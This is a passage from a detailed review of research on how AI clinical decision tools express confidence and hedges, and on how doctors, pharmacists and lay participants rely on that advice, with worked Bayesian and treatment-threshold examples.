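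The two papers share most of their authors but make opposite recommendations. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram because needless rechecks are safer than missed errors. Tsai and colleagues favour the simpler display because the graph may overload pharmacists during a fairly simple task. When the researchers were designing the tool, pharmacists asked to see the actual probabilities. A single percentage might have met that request with less to read than a histogram, but neither group of pharmacists saw one.

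### What surrounds the number

The ECG experiment by Knoery and colleagues used percentages, but it gives little reason to avoid them, because the tracings with high percentages may have been harder to read.

Clinicians rarely see a confidence figure alone, and other parts of the display can also change their decisions. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked 220 physicians to diagnose chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool, some of it wrong. The tool explained its advice either by highlighting the parts of the image that mattered most to its diagnosis or by showing similar images from earlier patients. The type of explanation affected the physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when they weren't aware of it.

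A test of numbers against words therefore needs the same explanation in both versions of the advice. If one version gives "82%" and highlights a shadow on the scan while the other gives "likely" and highlights nothing, the highlighting could cause any difference in reliance. Asking physicians what influenced them would not reliably identify the cause, since Prinster's participants could not always tell.

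### How to combine an estimate with a percentage

One advantage of a percentage over a word is that a clinician can calculate with it. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 patients with a suspected clot really have one. A doctor finds that one of these patients has a group of signs that occurs in 40% of people with a clot and 15% of people without. Those signs would occur in 800 of the patients with a clot and 1,200 of those without, so she puts this patient's chance of a clot at 800 in 2,000, or 40%.

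The tool has analysed blood tests that the doctor hasn't seen, and it gives this patient an 80% chance of having a clot. Suppose it gives that figure to 200 of the 10,000 patients. If it is well calibrated, 160 of the 200 have a clot and 40 do not. The signs she observed should appear in 40% of the 160, which is 64 patients, and in 15% of the 40, which is 6. Her patient is one of these 70, and 64 of them have a clot, so the combined probability is about 91%.

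Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the same answer in one line. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance of a clot divided by the chance of no clot:

combined odds = (doctor's odds × tool's odds) / starting odds

The doctor's 40% is odds of 0.67, the tool's 80% is odds of 4, and the starting rate of 20% is odds of 0.25. The combined odds are 0.67 × 4 / 0.25, or about 10.7, which is a probability of 91%.

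The correct answer is higher than both 40% and 80% because the doctor and the tool each found separate evidence that raised the chance above 20%. Many people would expect an answer between the two, but a doctor who split the difference would stop at 60%, which is far too low. Her weight of advice would be 0.5, while the correct answer corresponds to a weight of about 1.3. Bruun and colleagues capped such values at 1, which would hide the best possible response here.

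The right answer also depends on the starting rate. On a ward where half of the patients with these symptoms have a clot, the same two estimates of 40% and 80% combine to 73%. The doctor's 40% would then be evidence against a clot, because it is below the 50% she started from.

The calculation assumes that the doctor and the tool used separate evidence. If the tool's 80% was already based partly on her notes, raising it to 91% would count the signs she found twice. If the tool was well calibrated and used all the information she had, she should adopt its 80%. Whether her final estimate should be 80% or 91% therefore depends on what evidence the tool used, so a short note such as "80%, from blood tests only" would help her more than a more precise percentage.

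Verbal hedges make this even harder. If one doctor reads "likely" as 60% and another reads it as 80%, they would reach combined estimates of 80% and 91%, even if both calculated correctly.

Clinicians do not combine numerical probabilities with their own judgment perfectly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI system's probabilities for chest X-rays and compared the radiologists' estimates with a Bayesian benchmark. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also failed to account for the overlap between the two, although both came largely from the same image. Access to the AI's probabilities did not reliably improve their diagnoses.

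In the clot example, these two errors would move the doctor's estimate in opposite directions. If the tool had already used all of her evidence, the right answer would be 80%. Giving the tool too little weight would pull her estimate down towards 40%, and counting the shared evidence twice would push it up towards 91%. The errors might happen to cancel out for one patient but leave her far from the right answer for the next. A percentage makes the right calculation possible, but clinicians who combine it badly with their own judgment lose most of that advantage.

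Some clinicians hardly combine the AI's advice with their own judgment. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10% of the cases where their first answer was wrong. When clinicians are that reluctant to change their answers, the format of the confidence statement can make little difference.

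### Numbers, colours and labels outside medicine

Experiments with the general public show more clearly how people respond to different displays of confidence. In the study by Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues, 201 online participants identified plants and animals in photographs. For each photograph, an AI gave them six possible names, ranked by likelihood. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each name, and this group chose the right name for 57% of the photographs, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranked list.

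This is relevant to the trouble radiologists had with lists of five diagnoses in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. A ranked list looks the same whether its first entry is 90% or 30% likely. Adding percentages shows whether there is a clear favourite, and may remind readers to consider the lower entries when there isn't one. But the effect in the photograph study was modest, and participants would have done even better, at 59%, by always picking the AI's first choice. Numbers also had little effect on participants' confidence in their answers.

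Showing confidence can also make people less accurate. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to classify blurred images with help from one of three AI models. One model was less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Some participants saw only the model's best guess. Others saw all 16 possible categories shaded green, with darker shades for greater confidence.

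The shading raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best model, lowered them by 23% with the worst, and made no clear difference with the middling one. It also raised the odds that people switched their answers by 56% with the worst model and lowered them by 30% with the best, so the display increased reliance on the worst model.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that poor calibration was responsible, because the worst model's confidence matched its accuracy least. They acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from that of poor accuracy, since the same model had both. Some of the extra switching could also have occurred because participants who saw the shading might notice a second or third candidate, whereas the other display suggested only one category and gave them no alternatives to switch to.

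A number can also produce the same trade-off that the pharmacists made. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles with an AI's prediction and supporting information. When they saw the predicted probability, they recovered from 37.5% of wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% when they saw an explanation written by a language model. But they also agreed with fewer of the right predictions (75.8% compared with 84.2%). Seeing the AI's prediction raised accuracy well above the 24.6% people achieved alone, but adding probabilities or explanations did not clearly raise it further.

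Fregosi and colleagues instead described their AI in words, as "highly", "moderately" or "slightly" confident (in Italian), without percentages. They chose words because percentages, though usually considered more precise, are also open to interpretation. They point out that Bussone's study treated 75% as high confidence, while another treated it as medium. A reader who sees "75%" still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on.

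The 184 participants, members of the public, first answered 20 logic puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer with a confidence label and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to be right half the time. In eight puzzles the label was a good guide, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. In seven it was misleading, and in the other five it read "moderately confident".

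Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice when the labels were good guides, but by only 2 points when they were misleading. People tended to accept advice marked as highly confident even when it was wrong. When a right answer was labelled "slightly confident", people who had been wrong at first kept their answer far more often than they switched.

Fregosi and colleagues' experiment shows that short verbal labels can strongly influence reliance when they come from a fixed set of three. It can't show whether the labels were better than no labels, because no group saw the advice without them. Doctors interpret varied hedges inconsistently, but a reader who repeatedly sees the same three labels can at least work out their order. She still wouldn't know whether "highly confident" meant 75% or 95%, and she would need that number for the clot calculation.

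### Accuracy on similar patients

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) argue that decision support tools for physicians should report their past accuracy instead of their current confidence. They report that, in results from 272 participants, stating a system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but stating its accuracy on similar past cases did. They say the similar-case accuracy was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, and they make recommendations for designing clinical decision support and training its users.

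The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited 272 American adults from Prolific, with an average age of 37, and did not select for physicians. Participants guessed whether people in a Californian census survey earned more than $80,000 a year. The study used this task partly because it requires no expertise.

Participants saw a table with details such as age, education and working hours, and most also saw a prediction from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to group similar cases according to whether the AI tended to be right about them. The display showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group, for example "82.5%". Everyone did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus payment, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

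The last three columns below compare the odds of following the AI with the odds in the group that saw only its prediction. A figure of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

| What participants saw | Correct answers | Following right advice | Following wrong advice that came with a low figure | Following wrong advice that came with a high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
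| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The group that saw overall accuracy was shown the same "80%" for every case, so for them the last two columns only describe the same two sets of cases. Their results when the advice was wrong could be due to chance.

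People who saw the AI's overall accuracy followed it somewhat more in general but gained almost nothing. This makes sense because the figure is the same for every prediction, so nobody can use it to decide which ones to doubt. The same would be true of a clot detector with "82% accurate" on its start-up screen.

The evidence that showing an AI's accuracy on similar cases works better than showing its confidence score is much weaker. People who saw the ordinary confidence score got slightly more answers right than people who saw the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but Gurney and colleagues leave this out of their summary. The results were unlikely to differ much, because Behzad and colleagues chose cases in which the two figures were either both above 80% or both below it, so both groups received much the same hint.

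Showing accuracy on similar cases also didn't protect people from confident mistakes. In half of the AI's errors the displayed figure was misleadingly high, and people who saw it had almost twice the odds of following the wrong advice as people who saw no figure. For people who saw confidence scores, the odds were nearly three times as high as with no figure, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance, so accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable" only in the sense that it may have misled people less than confidence scores did.

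The gains in accuracy are also less certain than they appear. Behzad and colleagues compared each group with people who had no AI, which mixes the effect of the number with the effect of the prediction. The confidence group was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than people who saw only the prediction, and the similar-case group was 2.5 points more accurate. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the first difference is borderline and the second could easily be chance.

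Past accuracy might still help clinicians in a way this experiment didn't test, because Behzad's display gave only a percentage. If a tool printed 82% for both a rare case and a typical one, it could add "right in 9 of 12 similar patients" to the first and "right in 820 of 1,000" to the second. The doctor would see that the tool had been checked on few patients like the first. But the designers would have to decide what counts as similar, and a patient with a rare illness may look typical in everything the software records.

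Participants in the income study also learned the right answer immediately after each of 50 decisions, so they could discover for themselves how far to trust a high or low figure. Few doctors get such quick feedback. A doctor who follows an 82% recommendation and sends the patient home may hear nothing more unless the patient comes back.

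## Do the tools express doubt where they are likely to be wrong?

Hedges can help clinicians choose which recommendations to doubt only if they appear more often on wrong advice than on right advice. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, so readers could not use them this way. Whether hedges appear more often on wrong advice depends on the tool, so most of the evidence comes from tests of language models that involved no clinicians.

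### Where the hedges fall

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations about suspected clots, and 20 are wrong. It hedges 12 of the wrong ones and 16 of the right ones. Then 12 of the 28 hedged recommendations are wrong (43%), compared with 8 of the 72 unhedged ones (11%), so a hedged recommendation is about four times as likely to be wrong. If the tool had placed its 28 hedges at random, about 20% of both the hedged and unhedged recommendations would be wrong, and clinicians could not use the hedges to judge which advice was more likely to be wrong.

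A tool that hedges more often flags more of its errors, but each hedge is less informative. If the tool hedged 16 of its 20 wrong recommendations and 40 of the right ones, only 4 errors would go unhedged, but the clinician would have to check 56 hedged recommendations to find 16 errors (29%).

Researchers often summarise this performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong recommendation carries more doubt than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. Random hedging scores 0.5 and perfect hedging scores 1. The tool that hedged 28 recommendations scores 0.70.

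*Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) distinguishes calibration error, which measures whether confidence matches accuracy on average, from AUROC, which measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tool that gave 99% confidence to every right recommendation and 95% to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but its developer could catch every error by hedging all recommendations below 97%.

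Real hedges can fall well short of the clot example. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing, then coded the models' unprompted hedges.

| | Clot example | Random hedges | Five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 60% | 28% | 24.7% |
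| Right answers with a hedge | 20% | 28% | 11.1% |
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 43% | 20% | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 11% | 20% | 40.2% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The 64.0% is high partly because the models got about 44% of all their answers wrong. At the same hedging rates, a tool that made 20 errors in 100 recommendations would hedge about 5 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. About 17% of its unhedged advice would be wrong, compared with 20% of its advice overall, so the absence of a hedge would offer almost no reassurance.

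The coding may make the models' answers look more certain than they were. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges, but counted "likely" and "generally" as plain statements. Many readers would treat "A clot is likely" as a hedge, so the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt is probably somewhat below the reported 75.3%. Only 28 of the questions came from a test of clinical knowledge, and the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging.

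### Errors that carry no hedge

In the clot example, eight errors remain unhedged. A clinician who has learned that hedges mark doubtful advice may accept those errors more readily than she would if the tool never hedged.

Suppose a clinician follows 10 of a tool's 20 wrong recommendations when none of them are hedged. When the tool hedges 12 of the 20, she follows only 3 of those 12. If she still follows half of the 8 unhedged errors, her total falls to 7. But if the missing hedge reassures her and she follows 7 of those 8, her total is 10, the same as without any hedges.

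It is hard to find studies that directly test whether hedging some answers makes clinicians more likely to follow the unhedged ones. Kim's experiment offers a little evidence against this effect, because lay readers who saw impersonal hedges on some answers followed unhedged wrong answers about as often as readers who saw no hedges. But the hedges were random, so those readers had no reason to learn that an unhedged answer was safer. In Behzad's income study, misleadingly high figures did make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but a high figure reassures people more explicitly than a missing hedge does.

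In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied both on plain statements and on answers with words that stressed certainty. When the wording matched the accuracy of the answers, they learned what the words meant after about 20 rounds. When the system was overconfident, they relied on 81% of the emphatic answers in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% of those answers were right. They never fully corrected their view of the wording, even after several rounds in which it matched accuracy again. The experiment shows that people can learn to use a tool's wording as a guide, but it does not show whether the absence of a hedge makes them less careful.

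### A model's probability, its stated percentage and its words

To place hedges well, a developer needs to estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. There are several ways to do this with a language model, and they often give different results.

A language model builds its answer one piece of text at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. If a question has options A to D, researchers can record the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose, which is its internal probability. When a user asks the model how sure it is, it generates a figure such as "90%" in the same way as any other text. It generates hedging words that way too, and neither the figure nor the words have to match the internal probability. A tool could assign "clot" an internal probability of 60%, state its confidence as 90% and describe a clot as "possible".

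Free text makes the internal probability harder to measure, because a model can phrase the same diagnosis in many ways. Researchers often ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how many of the new answers contradict the original. If 2 of 10 contradict it, they put the model's internal confidence at 80%. This measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same wrong diagnosis ten times would score 100%.

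Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether a model's hedging words correspond to its internal confidence. For each model and type of task, they averaged the internal confidence behind every sentence that contained a given word. If a model wrote "likely" in three sentences with confidences of 70%, 80% and 90%, then "likely" stood for 80%. A model could still pass this test if its words didn't mean what people take them to mean, provided that it used each word consistently.

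The researchers tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions, which were not specific to medicine. On new questions of the same type, the average confidence associated with a word differed from the model's actual confidence by 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When they applied the average to a different type of question, the error grew to between 12 and 29 points. A clinician who worked out what "likely" meant in a tool's advice about chest pain might therefore be misled by the same word in its advice about rashes.

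The models' average internal confidence was also similar across different words, especially in some of the newest models, although individual values generally ranged from 0 to 100% within a task. This may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors on familiar tasks, because a word's average is easier to predict when all the words have nearly the same one.

Most models did rank their words in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between tasks (where 1 means an identical order) fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A clinician who reads "likely" and "possible" as O'Brien's GPs did may see a large difference in certainty where the model's internal confidence barely differs.

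### When clinical information is missing

A tool should express more doubt when it lacks the information to answer. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026). Five models each answered the questions and stated their confidence in each answer as a number.

In one part of the study, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete". The models' confidence hardly changed. The questions were the same as before and the models' accuracy hardly changed either, so there was little reason for their confidence to fall, but the researchers treat the result as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

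In the other part, a harder test, the researchers replaced the right answer in each list with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which became the only acceptable choice. They also calculated an unsafe confident error rate, the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly with a stated confidence above 80%.

| | Right, original questions | Unsafe confident errors, original questions | Chose "insufficient information", answer removed | Unsafe confident errors, answer removed |
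|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 3.4% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 18.0% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 24.8% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 22.2% | 15.6% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to choose "insufficient information", but it was much less confident when it was wrong. When the right answer was removed, GPT-5 stated high confidence in about 23% of its errors, compared with about 69% for GPT-4o. A rule that hedged every answer whose stated confidence was 80% or less would have flagged most of GPT-5's errors but missed most of GPT-4o's. Mistral stated high confidence in nearly every error it made, even on the original questions.

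The LLaMA figures are less reliable. The paper reports that the model gave wrong answers to 79.8% of the altered questions but confident wrong answers to 82.8%, which is impossible. If it answered wrongly whenever it did not choose "insufficient information", the first figure should be 84.4%.

LLaMA also had the widest gap between its stated confidence and its internal probability. On the altered questions, its stated confidence averaged 97%, while the internal probability of its chosen answers averaged 28%, barely above the 25% that each of four equally likely options would have. For GPT-4o, the two figures were close (86% and 88%), but it chose the acceptable answer only 38% of the time. Stated confidence can therefore match the internal probability and still be far too high. The researchers could not obtain internal probabilities for GPT-5.

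The altered questions are an imperfect test of missing clinical information, because they left the right diagnosis off the list of answers but kept all the patient's details. A doctor who knew the diagnosis would notice that it wasn't listed, but might hesitate to say that the information was insufficient. Deleting a blood result or the patient's medication history would be closer to what happens in a clinic.

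Sadi and colleagues removed information from questions, for example by changing one about Geronimo's tribe to "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer these incomplete questions about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Few of the questions were medical, but a tool with no record of a patient's recent bleed could make the same kind of guess when it says "Start anticoagulation," and the wording might not show it.

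Missing images cause similar problems. Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, describes a Stanford study in which GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of images that the researchers had never supplied. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that losing a valid mammogram did not prompt most of the models it tested to abstain. Some did abstain but gave that choice almost no confidence, so a developer could not assume that every abstention meant the model had detected the problem.

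### Radiology cases with the option to decline

Models may guess partly because of how developers score them. Sadi and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues, who argue that tests that measure only accuracy encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores higher, on average, by guessing.

In RadLE 2.0, a radiology test released in July 2026, sixteen models and a panel of radiologists diagnosed 200 difficult cases. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know". A right answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The test's developers, at the CRASH Lab of Ashoka University in India, have announced a full paper, but the results so far come from The Decoder's article *AI chatbots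 reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The maximum score was 2,000, or 10 points per case. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It gains 1,200 points and loses 800 for the other 80, for a total of 400. Another model answers only 120 cases, gets 96 right and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It scores 720 with fewer correct diagnoses. A fully confident answer raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right.

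The radiologists scored 988.7 on the main score, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists' accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a separate index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a radiologist. Open-weight models and models built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. According to the researchers, several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

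The main score combines accuracy with confidence, so Claude Fable 5's score of 758 doesn't show how many of its wrong diagnoses were confident. The cases were also deliberately hard, and the radiologists earned only about half of the available points. The results are weak evidence of how often a tool would be confidently wrong on routine scans.

Model confidence was more useful in a chest imaging study by Song and colleagues in Seoul. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that high confidence was associated with correct decisions by the people reading the scans. When its confidence was high, the model may have been right more often, readers may have followed its good advice more readily, or the scans may simply have been easier.

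### What has changed since 2024

In 2024, *Relying on the Unreliable* described language models as reluctant to express uncertainty at all, but this is no longer true of every model. GPT-5's stated confidence on the original exam questions averaged 81%, close to its accuracy of 83%, while GPT-4o's averaged 91% with an accuracy of 78%. When a test offers "I don't know" as an answer, some models now choose it often enough to improve their scores.

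Newer models have not all improved. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of invented answers, largely because the model declined more often, while xAI's Grok 4.5 gave more invented answers than its predecessor. The improvements also appear mainly when researchers ask for a confidence rating or offer a way to decline. The unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues coded were still a poor guide to error.

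Training a model to express confidence can help. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a radiology report-drafting model before and after training with a method called ConRad. Before training, output with a confidence of at least 6 out of 10 scored 0.426 for correctness, and output with a confidence of 10 scored only slightly higher, at 0.447. After training, the scores were 0.471 and 0.642. A hospital could use the trained model's ratings to decide which passages a radiologist should check first, but not to skip much checking. The trained model gave its highest rating only 53 times, compared with 1,379 times before training, and even output with that rating was far from fully correct.

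## Do higher stakes change how much the wording matters?

The wording of uncertainty matters when it could move a clinician's estimate past the point where she would change her decision. If she would start anticoagulation at either a 70% or a 90% chance of a clot, the patient gets the same drugs whichever of the two she takes "likely" to mean. The point where her decision changes depends on how much good and how much harm the treatment would do.

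### The treatment threshold

In 1975, the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for finding this point. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H. The gain is larger than the loss when

p > H / (H + B)

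Suppose anticoagulation helps a patient with a clot four times as much as it harms a patient without one. With H = 1 and B = 4, the treatment threshold is 20%. A hedge that lowers the clinician's estimate from 90% to 70% doesn't change the decision, because she should treat in either case, but one that lowers it from 25% to 15% reverses the decision, even though the drop is half as large.

Higher stakes do not necessarily move the threshold. If the harm (H) and the benefit (B) both become ten times as large, the threshold stays at 20%, but the loss from a mistake is ten times as large. Treating at 15% does a net harm of 0.25 units on average when H = 1 and B = 4, and 2.5 units when H = 10 and B = 40. The clinician then has more reason to find out what probability "unlikely" stands for, provided that the answer could move her estimate across the threshold.

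The threshold does move when the harm changes relative to the benefit. For a patient who had a bleed last month, the harm might rise to 4 and the benefit fall to 2, which puts the threshold at 67%. O'Brien's GPs usually read "likely" as 60% to 80%. Any reading in that range leads to treatment for the patient with no history of bleeding, but for the patient with the recent bleed, some of those readings are above the threshold and some are below it. With the 20% threshold, "possible" is the riskier word, because a quarter of the GPs put it at 20% or below.

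An instruction hides this problem because it has someone else's threshold built in. A tool that prints "Start anticoagulation" whenever the chance of a clot exceeds 20% will print it for both patients, since each has a 40% chance. The advice is right for only one of them, and the tool gives the clinician no probability to compare with her own threshold of 67%.

In 1980, Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a test, such as a scan for the clot. Their revised rule has two thresholds. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, tests first between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one. A hedge can change the decision at either threshold, but misreading it usually does less harm when it only leads to an unnecessary scan than when it changes the treatment.

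### What a missed drug would have to cost

The same reasoning applies to showing pharmacists how confident the system is. In the trial by Lester and colleagues, pharmacists who saw the histogram missed fewer wrong drugs but rejected more right ones, and each of those rejections requires a second check. The figures below are calculated from this small trial's percentages; the researchers did not report them.

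| | The trial, per 100 checks | Illustrative pharmacy, per 10,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles with the wrong drug | 24 | 150 |
| Fewer wrong drugs missed with the histogram | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| More right drugs rejected with the histogram | 2.3 | 502 |
| Needless rejections for each miss avoided | about 2 | about 78 |

Under the trial's conditions, the histogram was worth having if missing a wrong drug was more than about twice as bad as rejecting a right one. Few pharmacists would consider it only twice as bad. But this threshold depends on how common wrong drugs are, and nearly a quarter of the bottles in the trial held one.

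The illustrative pharmacy misfills 1.5% of its prescriptions and has a tool that is always right. The histogram led pharmacists to reject about 5 more of every 100 right drugs that the tool had approved. Because a real pharmacy handles far more right drugs than wrong ones, the histogram is worth using at this error rate only if missing a wrong drug is at least 78 times as bad as needlessly rejecting a right one. The 1.5% comes from research, cited by Lester and colleagues, on dispensing errors that occur despite pharmacists' checks, so the misfill rate before the check could be higher. At 5%, the ratio would fall to about 23.

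Lester and colleagues also report that an average American community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022. At the 1.5% rate, the histogram would add about 61 needless rejections a week and catch slightly less than one more wrong drug. The extra rejections are worth it if the mix-up involves a blood thinner, but not if it involves two vitamins. A pharmacy might reasonably show the histogram only for drugs that are dangerous to confuse, though the trial didn't test this.

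The extra rejections were at least more likely than random ones to catch a wrong drug. On the same assumptions, about 1 in 800 of the bottles that pharmacists accept without the histogram would hold the wrong drug, so finding one would take about 800 random checks, compared with about 79 extra rejections with the histogram.

These ratios are imprecise. If the histogram really prevented only half as many misses, which a trial of this size can't rule out, the ratio of 78 would become 156. Pharmacists might also behave differently outside the experiment, because one who meets one wrong drug in 67 bottles may be less alert than one who meets one in four.

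### Dangerous advice in intensive care

Clinicians rarely calculate a threshold, but they may still take more care when a mistake could kill the patient. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward in London, with a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and prescribed doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The researchers then showed the doctors scripted doses attributed to an AI tool, and the doctors could revise their prescriptions.

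Four of the six recommendations were safe. The other two were unsafe because they called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments. In a pilot described in the companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, other doctors agreed with 93% of these safety ratings.

The doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped those doses, but none took part in the study.

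According to Festor and colleagues, the unsafe advice came with no warning and looked as confident as the safe advice, but most doctors still recognised it as unsafe. A grossly wrong dose is easier for a specialist to spot than the plausible wrong diagnoses in Gaube's X-ray study, and hedged wording adds less when the error is already obvious. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of "unsafe" may have made doctors look better at stopping bad advice than they would be in practice.

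The doses the doctors then prescribed are less reassuring. The doctors' weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour, compared with 80). The vasopressor shift was larger partly because the unsafe doses were further from what doctors normally give, but it still means that a doctor could veto the tool's dose and move her own towards it. The doctors who moved most tended to be those who asked for a second opinion.

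Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors show that they looked at the tool's screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look significantly more at its explanations or at the patient's chart and monitor. One of the explanations described in words how much better the tool rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, which is close to a statement of confidence. If doctors don't consult such a statement more when the advice looks dangerous, placing it in a side panel may achieve little.

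The patients were all critically ill and the wording did not vary between groups, so this experiment can't show whether a hedge would matter more or less as the stakes rose. In another sepsis study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors advice from an AI system on six complex treatment decisions, and varied the form of that advice. The researchers had first compared the system's recommendations with the treatment of 6,928 real patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases.

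Each doctor saw one of three types of advice, which differed in how much of the reasoning they left to the doctor. Doctors who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who received a less prescriptive type of advice. The doctors with simple recommendations were not accepting them blindly, since always following the system would have led them to the optimal treatment in only 31.8% of decisions.

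In complex sepsis cases, where researchers scored the decisions, doctors made worse choices when the advice left more to them. This tempers the favourable findings for flags in the mental health emergency experiment, which had no right answers to score against. A definite recommendation may give doctors something specific to check against the patient. An explicit hedge, such as "Give 250 ml of fluid, though I'm not sure", might have worked differently from both definite advice and advice that left more to the doctor.

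The two sepsis studies, the pharmacist trial, and the mental health experiment did not vary how much the patient stood to lose, so they cannot show whether the effect of wording on clinicians grows or shrinks with the stakes.

Another weakness of most laboratory studies is that the participants' decisions cannot harm a patient. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, 223 doctors worked online and knew that their diagnoses would not affect a real patient. The researchers warn that this may have changed how much the doctors relied on the advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians followed an AI tool's predictions 86% of the time on average, but the researchers did not ask what stakes the clinicians had in mind. One clinician may have pictured a patient who would die if sent home and another a patient who would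 lose a night's sleep in hospital, and the two would have had different thresholds for the same case.

*Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that performance pressure improved decisions made with AI help. But that pressure falls on the person deciding, and clinicians might respond differently when most of the consequences fall on the patient, as they do in a clinic.

### Less time to check

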